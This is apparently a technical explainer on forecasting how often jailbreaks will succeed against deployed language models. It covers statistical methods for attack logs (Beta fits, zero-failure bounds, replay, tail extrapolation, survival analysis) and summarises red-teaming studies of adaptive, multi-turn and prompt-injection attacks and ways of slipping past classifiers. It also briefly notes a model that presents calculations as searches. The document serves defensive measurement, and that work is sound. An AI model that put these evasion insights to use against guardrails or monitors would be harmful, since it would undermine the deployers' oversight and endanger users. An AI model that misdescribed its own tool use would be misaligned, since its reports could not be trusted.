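The average error in the table is 2.5 points for SABER and 13.8 for the naive method. Across all combinations, this version beat the anchored one by 0.8 points at this range and did slightly worse on longer forecasts. Errors were consistently higher than with even counts.

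SABER was also fairly accurate with fewer requests. Fitting to 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and fitting to 40 raised it to 2.9.

In both tests, the missing data were selected at random, but attackers usually choose which requests to try, and how long to persist, based on how promising each request looks.

### Checking the fit before extending it

A Beta distribution can't describe every set of requests. With most values of α and β, it has one peak or rises steadily towards one end. It can have two peaks, but only at exactly 0 and 1, and the same two parameters set both peaks and everything between them.

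Zhang and colleagues found that a Beta distribution alone failed for the attack that disguises requests as computer code, when used against models protected by SAGE, the self-assessment defence. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others succeeded rarely, so the distribution of success rates had two humps. Many requests never succeeded, so the researchers added a group with p, the chance of success per attempt, fixed at zero and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest.

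| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted curve at 100 | Fitted curve at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

On all three models, the forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts was lower than the rate Zhang and colleagues had already measured at 100. They drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. They had fitted the curve by matching averages and variances instead of by maximum likelihood, so this isn't a direct test of SABER. But a better fitting method would still have had to fit a single Beta distribution to data with two humps.

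A deployer should run the same check before extending a fitted curve, comparing the curve with the observed success rates at several points inside the data, such as 1, 10, 30 and 100 attempts. If they don't match, the deployer has no reason to trust the curve at 1,000 attempts. The check has to use the version with only the fitted parameters, preferably corrected for β. The anchored version is built to pass through ASR@n, so it would match at that point however badly the distribution fitted.

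As a stricter check, the deployer can fit the curve to the first 20 attempts at each request, forecast the result at 100 attempts, and compare the forecast with the known result.

Feng and colleagues ran formal tests of fit on their twelve combinations. Nine passed, two failed and one was marginal. They suspect the poor fits had too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. The forecasts for the two combinations that failed were still within 2.3 points. The marginal one had the 6-point error.

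Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because a curve can match the logged data and still be wrong at higher numbers of attempts. In Biroli's comparison on the smaller of his two Qwen models, SABER's forecasts were as accurate as his own up to about 300 attempts but clearly worse beyond that. A deployer who checked only the first 100 attempts would have had no reason to prefer either forecast.

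The observed points can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues repeated their Gemma test with a different random seed and different hardware. The success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests broken fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of different requests broken depends largely on luck. A curve that misses such a point by five percentage points may therefore be no further off than the measurement itself.

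Some requests may be unbreakable with a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the forecast by 1 − π, where π is the share of unbreakable requests, so that the curve levels off below 100%. π is hard to estimate because a request with only failed attempts could be either unbreakable or just very hard to break.

### Why a log differs from a benchmark

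Researchers testing a guardrail choose a list of requests and try each one in the same way, whereas the attackers in a production log chose their own requests and techniques and decided when to stop.

Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and that the forecast may change if the requests do. If attackers concentrate on topics where a public jailbreak is known to work, the log will contain too many easy requests and the forecast will be too high for other topics. The forecast will be too low for obscure topics if most of the log comes from curious users trying the most famous and best-guarded ones.

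The deployer has to decide which logged prompts count as attempts at the same request, and this decision affects the forecast. If every prompt counts as a separate request, each request has one attempt, and the deployer can estimate only the average success rate. Suppose that average is 1%. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 39.6 matches that average exactly and gives an ASR@1000 of 73%. Another with α = 0.02 and β = 1.98 fits equally well but gives 12%. The deployer needs repeated attempts at the same request to distinguish between them.

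Attackers also tend to stop once they succeed, which makes the naive method badly overestimate the success rate. Suppose that each attempt at a request has a 10% chance of success, and that many attackers try it until they succeed. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt has an observed success rate of 100%, and one who needs ten attempts has a rate of 10%. Averaged across all the attackers, the observed rate is about 26%, more than twice the true figure.

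The Beta fit doesn't have this problem. Kazdan and colleagues showed that a rule for choosing the next attempt leaves the best-fitting α and β unchanged, as long as the rule depends only on successes and failures already in the data. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who stops at the first success.

The fit doesn't account for attackers who quit because they are making little progress. Someone who gets three flat refusals may quit, while someone who gets three partial answers carries on. The fit uses only the fact that all six attempts failed, so it treats the abandoned request as no harder than the other, and its forecast of success on abandoned requests will probably be too high. Bans can make the forecast too low. If a deployer closes accounts whose classifier scores come close to the threshold, it cuts off the attackers who were nearest to succeeding, and the fit gives their requests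 too little weight.

False successes can also end a series of attempts early, as they did in the Best-of-N experiments. If a deployer relabels an old log with a better judge, some requests that were marked as broken will become short runs of failures, which the Beta fit can still use.

The deployer also has to decide what it is forecasting. ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying one request. An attacker who would accept any prohibited answer can switch to a new request each time, and Feng and colleagues give a separate formula for this:

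1 − (β / (α + β))^N

With α = 0.4 and β = 39.6, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request has about a 40% chance of success. An attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt has a 63% chance, because they don't spend all 100 attempts on a request that may be very hard.

The forecast also has to be adjusted for harmless prompts in the log. If a share h of N logged prompts are attacks, the number of attempts to use in the formula is about N × h. For example, if one prompt in a hundred is an attack, 100,000 prompts contain about 1,000 attempts. Deployers rarely know h well. With the short formula and α = 0.4, overestimating h by a factor of ten would make the forecast share of unbroken requests too small by a factor of about 2.5.

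A deployer could use the log to choose realistic requests and techniques, then test them on a copy of the system. Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. This puts most of the effort into the hardest requests. In simulations, this method beat dividing attempts equally by a wide margin when a few requests were much harder than the rest, though the researchers couldn't isolate the benefit on real data.

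Both research groups assume that each request has a fixed chance of success on every attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who revise their prompts after each failure. A better-fitting distribution wouldn't help with those attackers, because their chance of success changes during the campaign.

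## Forecasting when every logged attempt has failed

SABER needs some successful attempts in the log. If every logged attempt has failed, the best-fitting Beta distribution gives every request a zero chance of success, so the forecast is also zero. A deployer can start from the number of failures, but it will learn much more by sending the failed prompts again.

### What a count of failures allows

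Suppose a log contains 3,000 independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and all of them failed. If p were 0.1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05, and less often if p were higher. The deployer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 0.1%.

After n failed attacks and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

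The bound still permits a serious risk. If p is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

A Bayesian forecaster gets a lower figure from the same log. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first attempt. After n failures, the chance that the next k attempts also fail is then:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

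With n = 3,000 and k = 1,000 this is 75%, so the chance of a breach is 25%.

The 63% figure assumes the highest value of p consistent with the data at this confidence level. The 25% figure averages over all values of p, weighted by how plausible each is given the failures, and most of the weight is well below 0.1%. A deployer planning for a bad case might use 63%, but 25% is the forecast to record and later compare with what happened.

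The second figure depends on the prior. A Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values close to 0 and 1, lowers it to 13%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate estimate this prior gives, (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K events in N trials, so that a behaviour never observed isn't assigned a rate of zero. For 3,000 failed attacks and no successes, the estimate is 0.017%.

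*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when a forecaster combines several bounds. If the deployer split the log into ten topics with 300 failures each, the bound for each topic would be 1%. Combining these bounds over 100 more attempts per topic would put the chance of a breach above 99.9%, although splitting the log changes neither the data nor the total number of future attempts. Separate uniform priors for the ten topics give a similarly high 94%.

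A count of failures also does little to distinguish between rates far below 3/n. The 3,000 failures are about 4.5 times as likely if p is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, which is useful evidence. They are only 1.015 times as likely if p is 0.0005% as if it is 0.001%, yet over a million attempts those two rates would produce about five and ten breaches. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses comparisons like these to work out how large a test has to be. If p is 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

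### When the failures aren't independent

Attackers often send variations of a few prompts, and these tend to fail together. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by the design effect:

1 + (g − 1)ρ

Here g is the average number of attempts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 failures then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on p rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. At that bound, if the next 1,000 prompts were independent, the chance of a breach could be as high as 97%.

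Kaur describes this adjustment as a rough approximation. It also needs a value for ρ, which the deployer can't estimate from a log in which every attempt failed. The deployer would have to use a value estimated from tests in which some attempts succeeded.

When an attacker revises each prompt after reading the last refusal, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If the 3,000 failures came from 30 campaigns of 100 attempts each, the deployer has observed only 30 failed trials, and the bound is roughly a 10% chance of success per campaign. This bound applies only to campaigns of similar length and skill, so it doesn't cover an attacker who continues for 1,000 attempts.

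Failures by incompetent attackers are weak evidence however many there are. If a certain kind of campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak guardrail and 10% against a strong one, one failure divides the odds that the guardrail is weak by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against the strong guardrail, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Failures of crude attacks that would fail against almost any guardrail also change the odds little. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against a weak guardrail by using a system known to be capable of the harmful output. A deployer could do this by running its logged prompts against a deliberately weakened copy of its own system.

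### Replaying failed prompts

The Best-of-N experiments showed that a prompt that failed once may work on another try. To estimate how often it works, the deployer can replay it many times on an isolated copy of the system and have the judge decide which answers would count as breaches. The share of answers judged to be breaches is an estimate of the prompt's elicitation probability. If 3 of 10,000 answers are breaches, that probability is about 0.03%, even though the original log entry showed only a refusal.

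*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Each request was worded plainly, with no jailbreak techniques.

| Model | Harmful answer when the model picks its most likely words | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
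| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request gets one answer, but replay separates them.

The right-hand column may be too high, because with 10,000 answers per request even a very accurate judge will report some false breaches.

Very small probabilities are expensive to measure by replay. A prompt that works one time in a million needs about ten million answers to produce ten breaches. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

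estimated p = average of h × (chance of the answer from the real model / chance of the answer from the unsafe version)

Here h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the real model to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a success. This method matched the results of ordinary replay while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to precisely estimate the probabilities of individual rare events.

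Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents the model can't use it. It also produces a lot of harmful text. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during testing. This is one reason to extrapolate from milder results instead.

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without trying to disguise it. Some rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 samples to 11% of the original wordings, compared with 61% when using the most harmful rewording of each. A deployer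 that replays only the logged wording could badly underestimate the chance that a slightly different prompt would succeed.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Future attackers will send new prompts, and a few will probably have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the log. In February 2025, Anthropic published the Gumbel-tail method, which forecasts how high these probabilities will go. It works even if no prompt has yet produced a breach, provided the deployer can measure the prompts' small elicitation probabilities. All logarithms below are natural.

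1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p always gives a higher score. For example, p = 10^−6 scores −2.63, p = 10^−4 scores −2.22 and p = 50% scores 0.37.
3. Rank the scores. Let S be the share of all prompts, including future ones, that score above a given level. For the i-th highest score, estimate S as i/(m + 1).
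4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in future.
6. Convert the forecast score back into a probability, using p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For step 5, the worst of n prompts should have roughly the score that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so log S = −log n. Putting this into the equation of the line gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore:

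ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Anthropic's published formula has −b where this one has +b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign, +b. The example below shows that the sign makes a large difference.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Under the Gumbel pattern, the share of values above a high level x is approximately:

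S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ and β are constants, so log S falls linearly as x rises. Anthropic gives an informal argument, based on how a model's prediction errors shrink during training, that elicitation scores should follow this pattern. This isn't a proof, so a deployer has to check whether its own highest scores lie on a line.

### A worked example

Suppose the deployer replays 1,000 failed prompts. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10^−4. From the one-in-100 prompt to the one-in-1,000 prompt, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies −log p by two thirds again for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

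| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Chance of at least one breach if each prompt is sent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | 73% |

For this line, a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. The misprinted sign would change the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to 99%.

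The last column is higher than the one before it because the worst prompt isn't the only one that can succeed. With a million prompts, hundreds of others have a small chance each. Anthropic calls the combined chance the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

The forecaster gets the last column by averaging p over the whole line, which gives about 1.3 in a million per prompt, and applying the equal-attempts formula to n new prompts. This assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that prompts outside the top 1% contribute almost nothing.

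The count of failures alone would have been far less informative. After 1,000 single failures, the rule of three puts the average success rate below 0.3%, a limit more than 2,000 times the average from the line. That limit doesn't rule out a breach within the next few hundred attempts, whereas the line makes one unlikely in the next 10,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, then compared the forecast with the measured value. In most tests, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through that model to compute.

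The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have missed by a factor in the thousands to produce that average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, less than 0.02 on average.

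In forecasts of the worst of 10,000 prompts, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Overestimating is safer for a deployer, but Anthropic found in a related test that the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to step 3. The formula i/(m + 1) tends to overstate slightly how common the highest scores are, which makes the fitted line rise too fast. Other formulas can remove this bias on average, but not the noise from using only ten points.

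One smaller test came closer to what a deployer would do with a log. Anthropic sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key ingredient or term. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When no prompt in the sample had reached 50% harmful answers but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. A keyword can appear in a useless or wrong answer, so the test shows that the method can forecast keyword counts, which are easier to measure than real help.

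Two features of the experiments also favour the method. The attackers never adapted, because the language model wrote every prompt independently and without seeing the replies. The sample and the later prompts came from the same source, so the kind of prompt did not change. Anthropic acknowledges both limits.

### Kinds of prompts missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real users' prompts from the part of the WildChat collection marked as toxic. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

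In their analysis, a forecast can be too low for two reasons. The true tail may curve away from the line, so that dangerous prompts become more common than the line predicts. The sample may also lack a rare kind of prompt that turns up later, in which case the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the sample, however well it fits them. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 later prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

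A deployer faces this problem whenever it replays a random part of its log. If a new technique accounts for one attempt in a thousand, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. Replaying a few prompts from every cluster of similar attempts would reduce that risk, but the forecaster would then have to weight the results by cluster size before fitting the line. Neither kind of sample can include a technique that nobody has used yet.

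Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large "deployment" set, and penalised the model for errors in forecasting failures in the large set from the small one. In a game where the model had to protect a password, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability also fell. With a gentler version of the training on the toxic prompts, the error fell by a factor of 3.2.

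An early version without safeguards made the forecasts more accurate but also raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then blocked training updates that would raise a prompt's risk. They haven't tested the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues used a different method to forecast the worst prompt. They estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used them to predict the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of sampled prompts with a probability no higher than t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability above t is 1 − F(t)^n. The predictions were close to the measured results. But the split was random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of the same requests, and the forecast covered only about twice as many prompts as the sample. Without a fitted line, this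 formula also can't predict a probability higher than any in the sample.

### The highest probability as a live gauge

Anthropic suggests using the highest elicitation probability so far as a live measure of how close a model is to producing prohibited output. A deployer could replay each day's failed attempts, update the maximum, and use the line to estimate how much longer the deployment will stay low-risk.

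The maximum can never fall, and it rises as more prompts arrive, even if attackers learn nothing. In the worked example, it should rise from about 0.01% after the first 1,000 prompts to 0.2% after the first 10,000. A deployer who treated every new record as a warning would raise false alarms.

The comparison with the line is more useful. If the line is right, the worst of 10,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2.6% and about a 2% chance of exceeding 5%. A prompt that reaches 5% this early is good evidence that attackers have found something new, or that the line was wrong to begin with. Either way, the deployer should stop relying on the old forecast. After a model update, the old maximum is meaningless until the deployer replays the prompts on the new version.

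### How closely a replay matches the live system

All of this depends on the copy behaving like the real system. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested replay on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had a new model write a replacement, and counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they compared the forecasts with live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

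According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The replays had 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, compared with 35.2 in live traffic. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall, although replay usually did better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

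To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference from the live rates had to come from the test environment. Differences between the test and live environments accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environments differed partly because tools such as web search are hard to reproduce.

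Before replaying attacks on a copy of its system, a deployer can run the same check to see whether the copy behaves like the live system. If its log contains no breaches, it can compare the rates of more common events, such as refusals or each classifier firing. If the copy lacks the live system's instructions, files or memory, the replay doesn't reproduce the logged attack.

OpenAI's method replays each conversation once, so it measures how common a behaviour is across all traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect it to detect behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for those. Severe jailbreaks may well be rarer than that, so a forecaster would instead replay the suspicious prompts many times.

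### Classifiers that always give the same answer

Replay helps only when chance affects the outcome. Many input classifiers always give the same text the same score. If such a classifier blocks a prompt once, it will block it in all 10,000 replays, and the deployer will learn nothing about a slightly different prompt. Replay does help with a self-check such as SAGE, which Zhang and colleagues found can change its verdict between attempts.

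Replaying an attack can also help when an output classifier always makes the same decision about the same answer, because the model may write a different answer each time. Out of 10,000 answers, the classifier might block 9,990 and miss 10.

If the input classifier blocked a prompt, the deployer can switch that classifier off on the isolated copy and replay the prompt against the remaining guardrails. This measures the chance of a breach if an equivalent prompt got past the classifier, but it doesn't measure how likely such a prompt is to get past.

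### What a classifier's margin adds

The margin, the distance between a classifier's score and its blocking threshold, gives some information about how close the classifier is to failing. Suppose a classifier has blocked 10,000 distinct attack prompts, of which 1,000 scored within 0.30 of the threshold, 100 within 0.20 and 10 within 0.10. The count falls tenfold with each step of 0.10, so if the trend continues, it reaches one at the threshold. About one prompt in 10,000 should then get past the classifier, and the chance that at least one of the next 10,000 does so is about 63%. Now suppose a second classifier has also blocked 10,000 prompts, but only 10 scored within 0.30 of the threshold. The rule of three gives the same upper bound on the attack success rate for both classifiers, but the margins suggest that the first is much closer to failing.

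Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, similarly used distance from a threshold. They set the models to always pick their most likely words, so only the choice of prompt was random. Starting from random prompts, they kept those whose answers came closest to a severity threshold, generated variations of them, and repeated the process. The probability of reaching the threshold is the product of the shares that passed each round. For example, if 10% of prompts pass the first round, 10% of their variations pass the second, and 5% of the next set reach the threshold, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. The method needed as few as 200 tests.

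But they measured excessively long and repetitive answers, and their prompts were artificial strings of tokens. They warn that the probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in deployment. Neither this work nor Anthropic's shows that the margins of a jailbreak classifier follow a straight line. The scores might cluster just above the threshold without crossing it, perhaps because the classifier reliably detects one essential word.

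A small margin also doesn't mean that the attacker was close to getting help. The classifier scores how much a prompt resembles prohibited requests. An attacker can lower the score by making the request too vague or garbled for the model to interpret. The margin then shrinks while the elicitation probability falls, and a forecaster who looked only at margins would wrongly conclude that the attacker was making progress.

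The deployer can check for this by combining the two measurements. Suppose one blocked prompt has a margin of 0.03 and another has a margin of 0.25. With the input classifier off, the first produces a breach once in 100,000 replays and the second in 40% of replays. The second is probably more worrying, because an attacker who reworded it to get past the classifier without changing the request would get working help within a few tries. A prompt with both a small margin and a high elicitation probability is the clearest kind of near miss.

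## Turning a number of attempts into a date

A deployer planning staffing or an update needs a forecast in days, not attempts. To convert attempts into days, the deployer needs the number of attempts that arrive each day and the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds after a run of failures. If the hazard is 0.04% and 200 attempts arrive in a day, the chance of a breach that day is at most about 8%. Both numbers can change during a campaign, and the hazard can rise or fall.

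### When attackers only repeat themselves

Suppose the difficulty of requests follows the Beta distribution that SABER fits, and an attacker keeps trying one request without learning anything. After n failures, the hazard is:

α / (α + β + n)

The deployer has to take α and β from tests in which some attempts succeeded. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation.

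| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

For this attacker, the failures are reassuring because they are evidence that the request was hard from the start. Whatever the spread of difficulties, the hazard can fall or stay level but can't rise, as long as each request has a fixed chance of success.

When β is small compared with n, the chance that at least one of the next k attempts succeeds is about:

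1 − (n / (n + k))^α

After 1,000 failures, the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5^0.4, or about 24%. The median wait after n failures is n × (2^(1/α) − 1) more attempts, which is about 4,660 for n = 1,000 and α = 0.4. This wait is proportional to n, so after 2,000 failures it would be about 9,300.

At 200 attempts a day, 4,660 attempts take 23 days. If the rate starts at 200 a day and grows steadily, doubling every week, they take 12 days. At a constant rate, the daily chance of a breach falls from 7% on the first day to 1.4% on the 24th. With weekly doubling, it levels off at about 4%, because the extra attempts offset the fall in the hazard.

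The median is a poor guide to the date of the breach. In the steady case, there is a 10% chance that the breach comes within about 300 attempts, or a day and a half, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 315,000 attempts, or over four years. The average wait can't be used instead, because it is infinite when α is 1 or less.

The result also depends heavily on α. With α = 0.3 the median wait is 45 days, and with α = 0.5 it is 15. In Biroli's model the exponent rises, so the hazard would fall more slowly than the Beta formula predicts. If the exponent had reached 1 by the thousandth attempt and stayed there, the median wait would be another 1,000 attempts, or five days.

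Unbreakable requests have the opposite effect. If 10% of requests can never succeed and the rest follow the Beta distribution above, a request that has survived 1,000 attempts has about a 51% chance of being unbreakable. The chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts then drops from 24% to 12%, and there is no longer a finite median wait, because the attack will more likely than not never succeed.

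### When attackers learn

An attacker can also learn from a failure, for example by finding out which wording triggers a refusal. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that the attacker learns from each failed attempt while a fixed guardrail stays the same. In its tests, two attacks that adapt this way defeated both fixed defences.

Suppose that after the same 1,000 failures the hazard is again 0.04%, but the attacker's improvements double it with every 1,000 further attempts. The chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts is then 44% instead of 24%, and the median wait at 200 attempts a day is less than six days instead of 23.

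*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) treats an attack as a series of exchanges that each reveal some information about the guardrail, so limiting the number and length of exchanges also limits the total an attacker can learn. A reply of only "blocked" or "allowed" reveals at most one bit, whereas a refusal with an explanation can reveal far more. Rate limits therefore slow a learning attacker by reducing both the number of attempts and how much the attacker learns from them.

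Experiments disagree about how much attackers gain from feedback in practice. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacking model trained to plant malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With at most three injections per task, the attacker succeeded about 39% of the time when it could see its earlier attempts and their results, and 30% of the time without any of that feedback. Removing only its earlier attempts lowered its success rate by about 3 percentage points, and removing only the target's updated behaviour lowered it by about 2, so neither alone accounted for most of the benefit.

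Researchers testing misuse monitors for Google's Gemini found no such benefit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they gave an attacking model up to ten turns at each of 100 requests. After each turn, it learned whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran every request 20 times and compared the results with what an attacker would achieve by repeating the first turn independently:

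1 − (1 − M/20)^T

Here M is the number of runs that succeeded on the first turn, and T is the number of turns. If 4 of 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, five independent repeats would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Averaged over the requests, repetition beat adaptation for every number of turns above one. Applying this formula to only 20 runs tends to understate what repetition would achieve, so the comparison slightly favoured the adaptive attacker.

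Better instructions for the attacking model raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but repetition still worked better than adaptation. Showing the model a few successful and failed attacks from other runs made adaptation more effective than repetition, but by a negligible margin.

One possible explanation is that the attacker in *CoER* had been trained, while the Gemini attacker only had instructions. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't assume that attackers who read refusals are getting better, and has to check the log for evidence.

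### Testing for a trend

The Gemini comparison requires successful attacks, which a deployer may not have, but near misses can take their place. If an attacker only repeats random variations of one request against an unchanged guardrail, the share of near misses should stay roughly level. A rise suggests the prompts are improving and the hazard may be rising too.

Suppose a campaign contains 40 attempts at one request, with 2 near misses in the first 20 and 9 in the last 20. The forecaster can shuffle the order many times and count how often the second half contains at least 9 of the 11 near misses. This happens about 1.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a single campaign. In a log of 1,000 campaigns, though, about 15 would show a rise this unusual even if no attacker was learning. Testing each flagged campaign again on its next 40 attempts would remove most of these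 false positives.

The test has to use attempts from a single campaign at a single request. If weak attackers quit early, a log that pools campaigns will show more near misses among later attempts, even if no attacker has improved. Pooling requests can hide learning, because attackers succeed at the easiest ones first and the later attempts are at harder ones.

If the trend is in classifier scores, the deployer should also replay the early and late prompts to check that the elicitation probability has risen too.

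A new technique may raise the hazard suddenly. An attacker who has failed 1,000 times with disguised text and then switches to a long, friendly conversation has started a new series of attempts. The 1,000 failures still show that disguised text rarely works for this request, but they are weak evidence about whether the conversation will work.

### What survival studies measured

Medical researchers have long had to estimate waiting times when some patients leave a trial before anything happens to them. Their methods, called survival analysis, also suit attack logs, because many campaigns end before they succeed. The main tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

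share still unbroken = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × …

Here n_i is the number of campaigns still running at the start of period i, and d_i is the number that succeed during it. Suppose 100 campaigns make ten attempts each, 5 succeed, and 35 of the others quit. Of the 60 that make ten more attempts, 6 succeed. The estimated chance that a campaign has not succeeded after 20 attempts is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the estimated chance of success within 20 attempts is 14.5%. Dividing the 11 successes by 100 campaigns would give only 11%, because it treats the campaigns that quit as if they had continued and failed. The estimate assumes that the campaigns that quit were no closer to success than those that continued.

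*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to attacks on AI agents. The study used 176 prompts covering 44 harmful tasks, with up to ten attack strategies for each prompt. In each strategy, an attacking model adopted a harmless-looking persona and pursued the task in stages over up to ten turns, changing its approach after refusals. The study measured the "time" to the first jailbreak as the number of strategies tried.

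After ten strategies in English, the attack had succeeded on about 29% of prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant of the five models, and about 85% with Qwen3-Next, the least resistant. Most of the harm came from the first five strategies. Depending on the model, they reached 87% to 94% of the ten-strategy score for how much of each task the agent completed.

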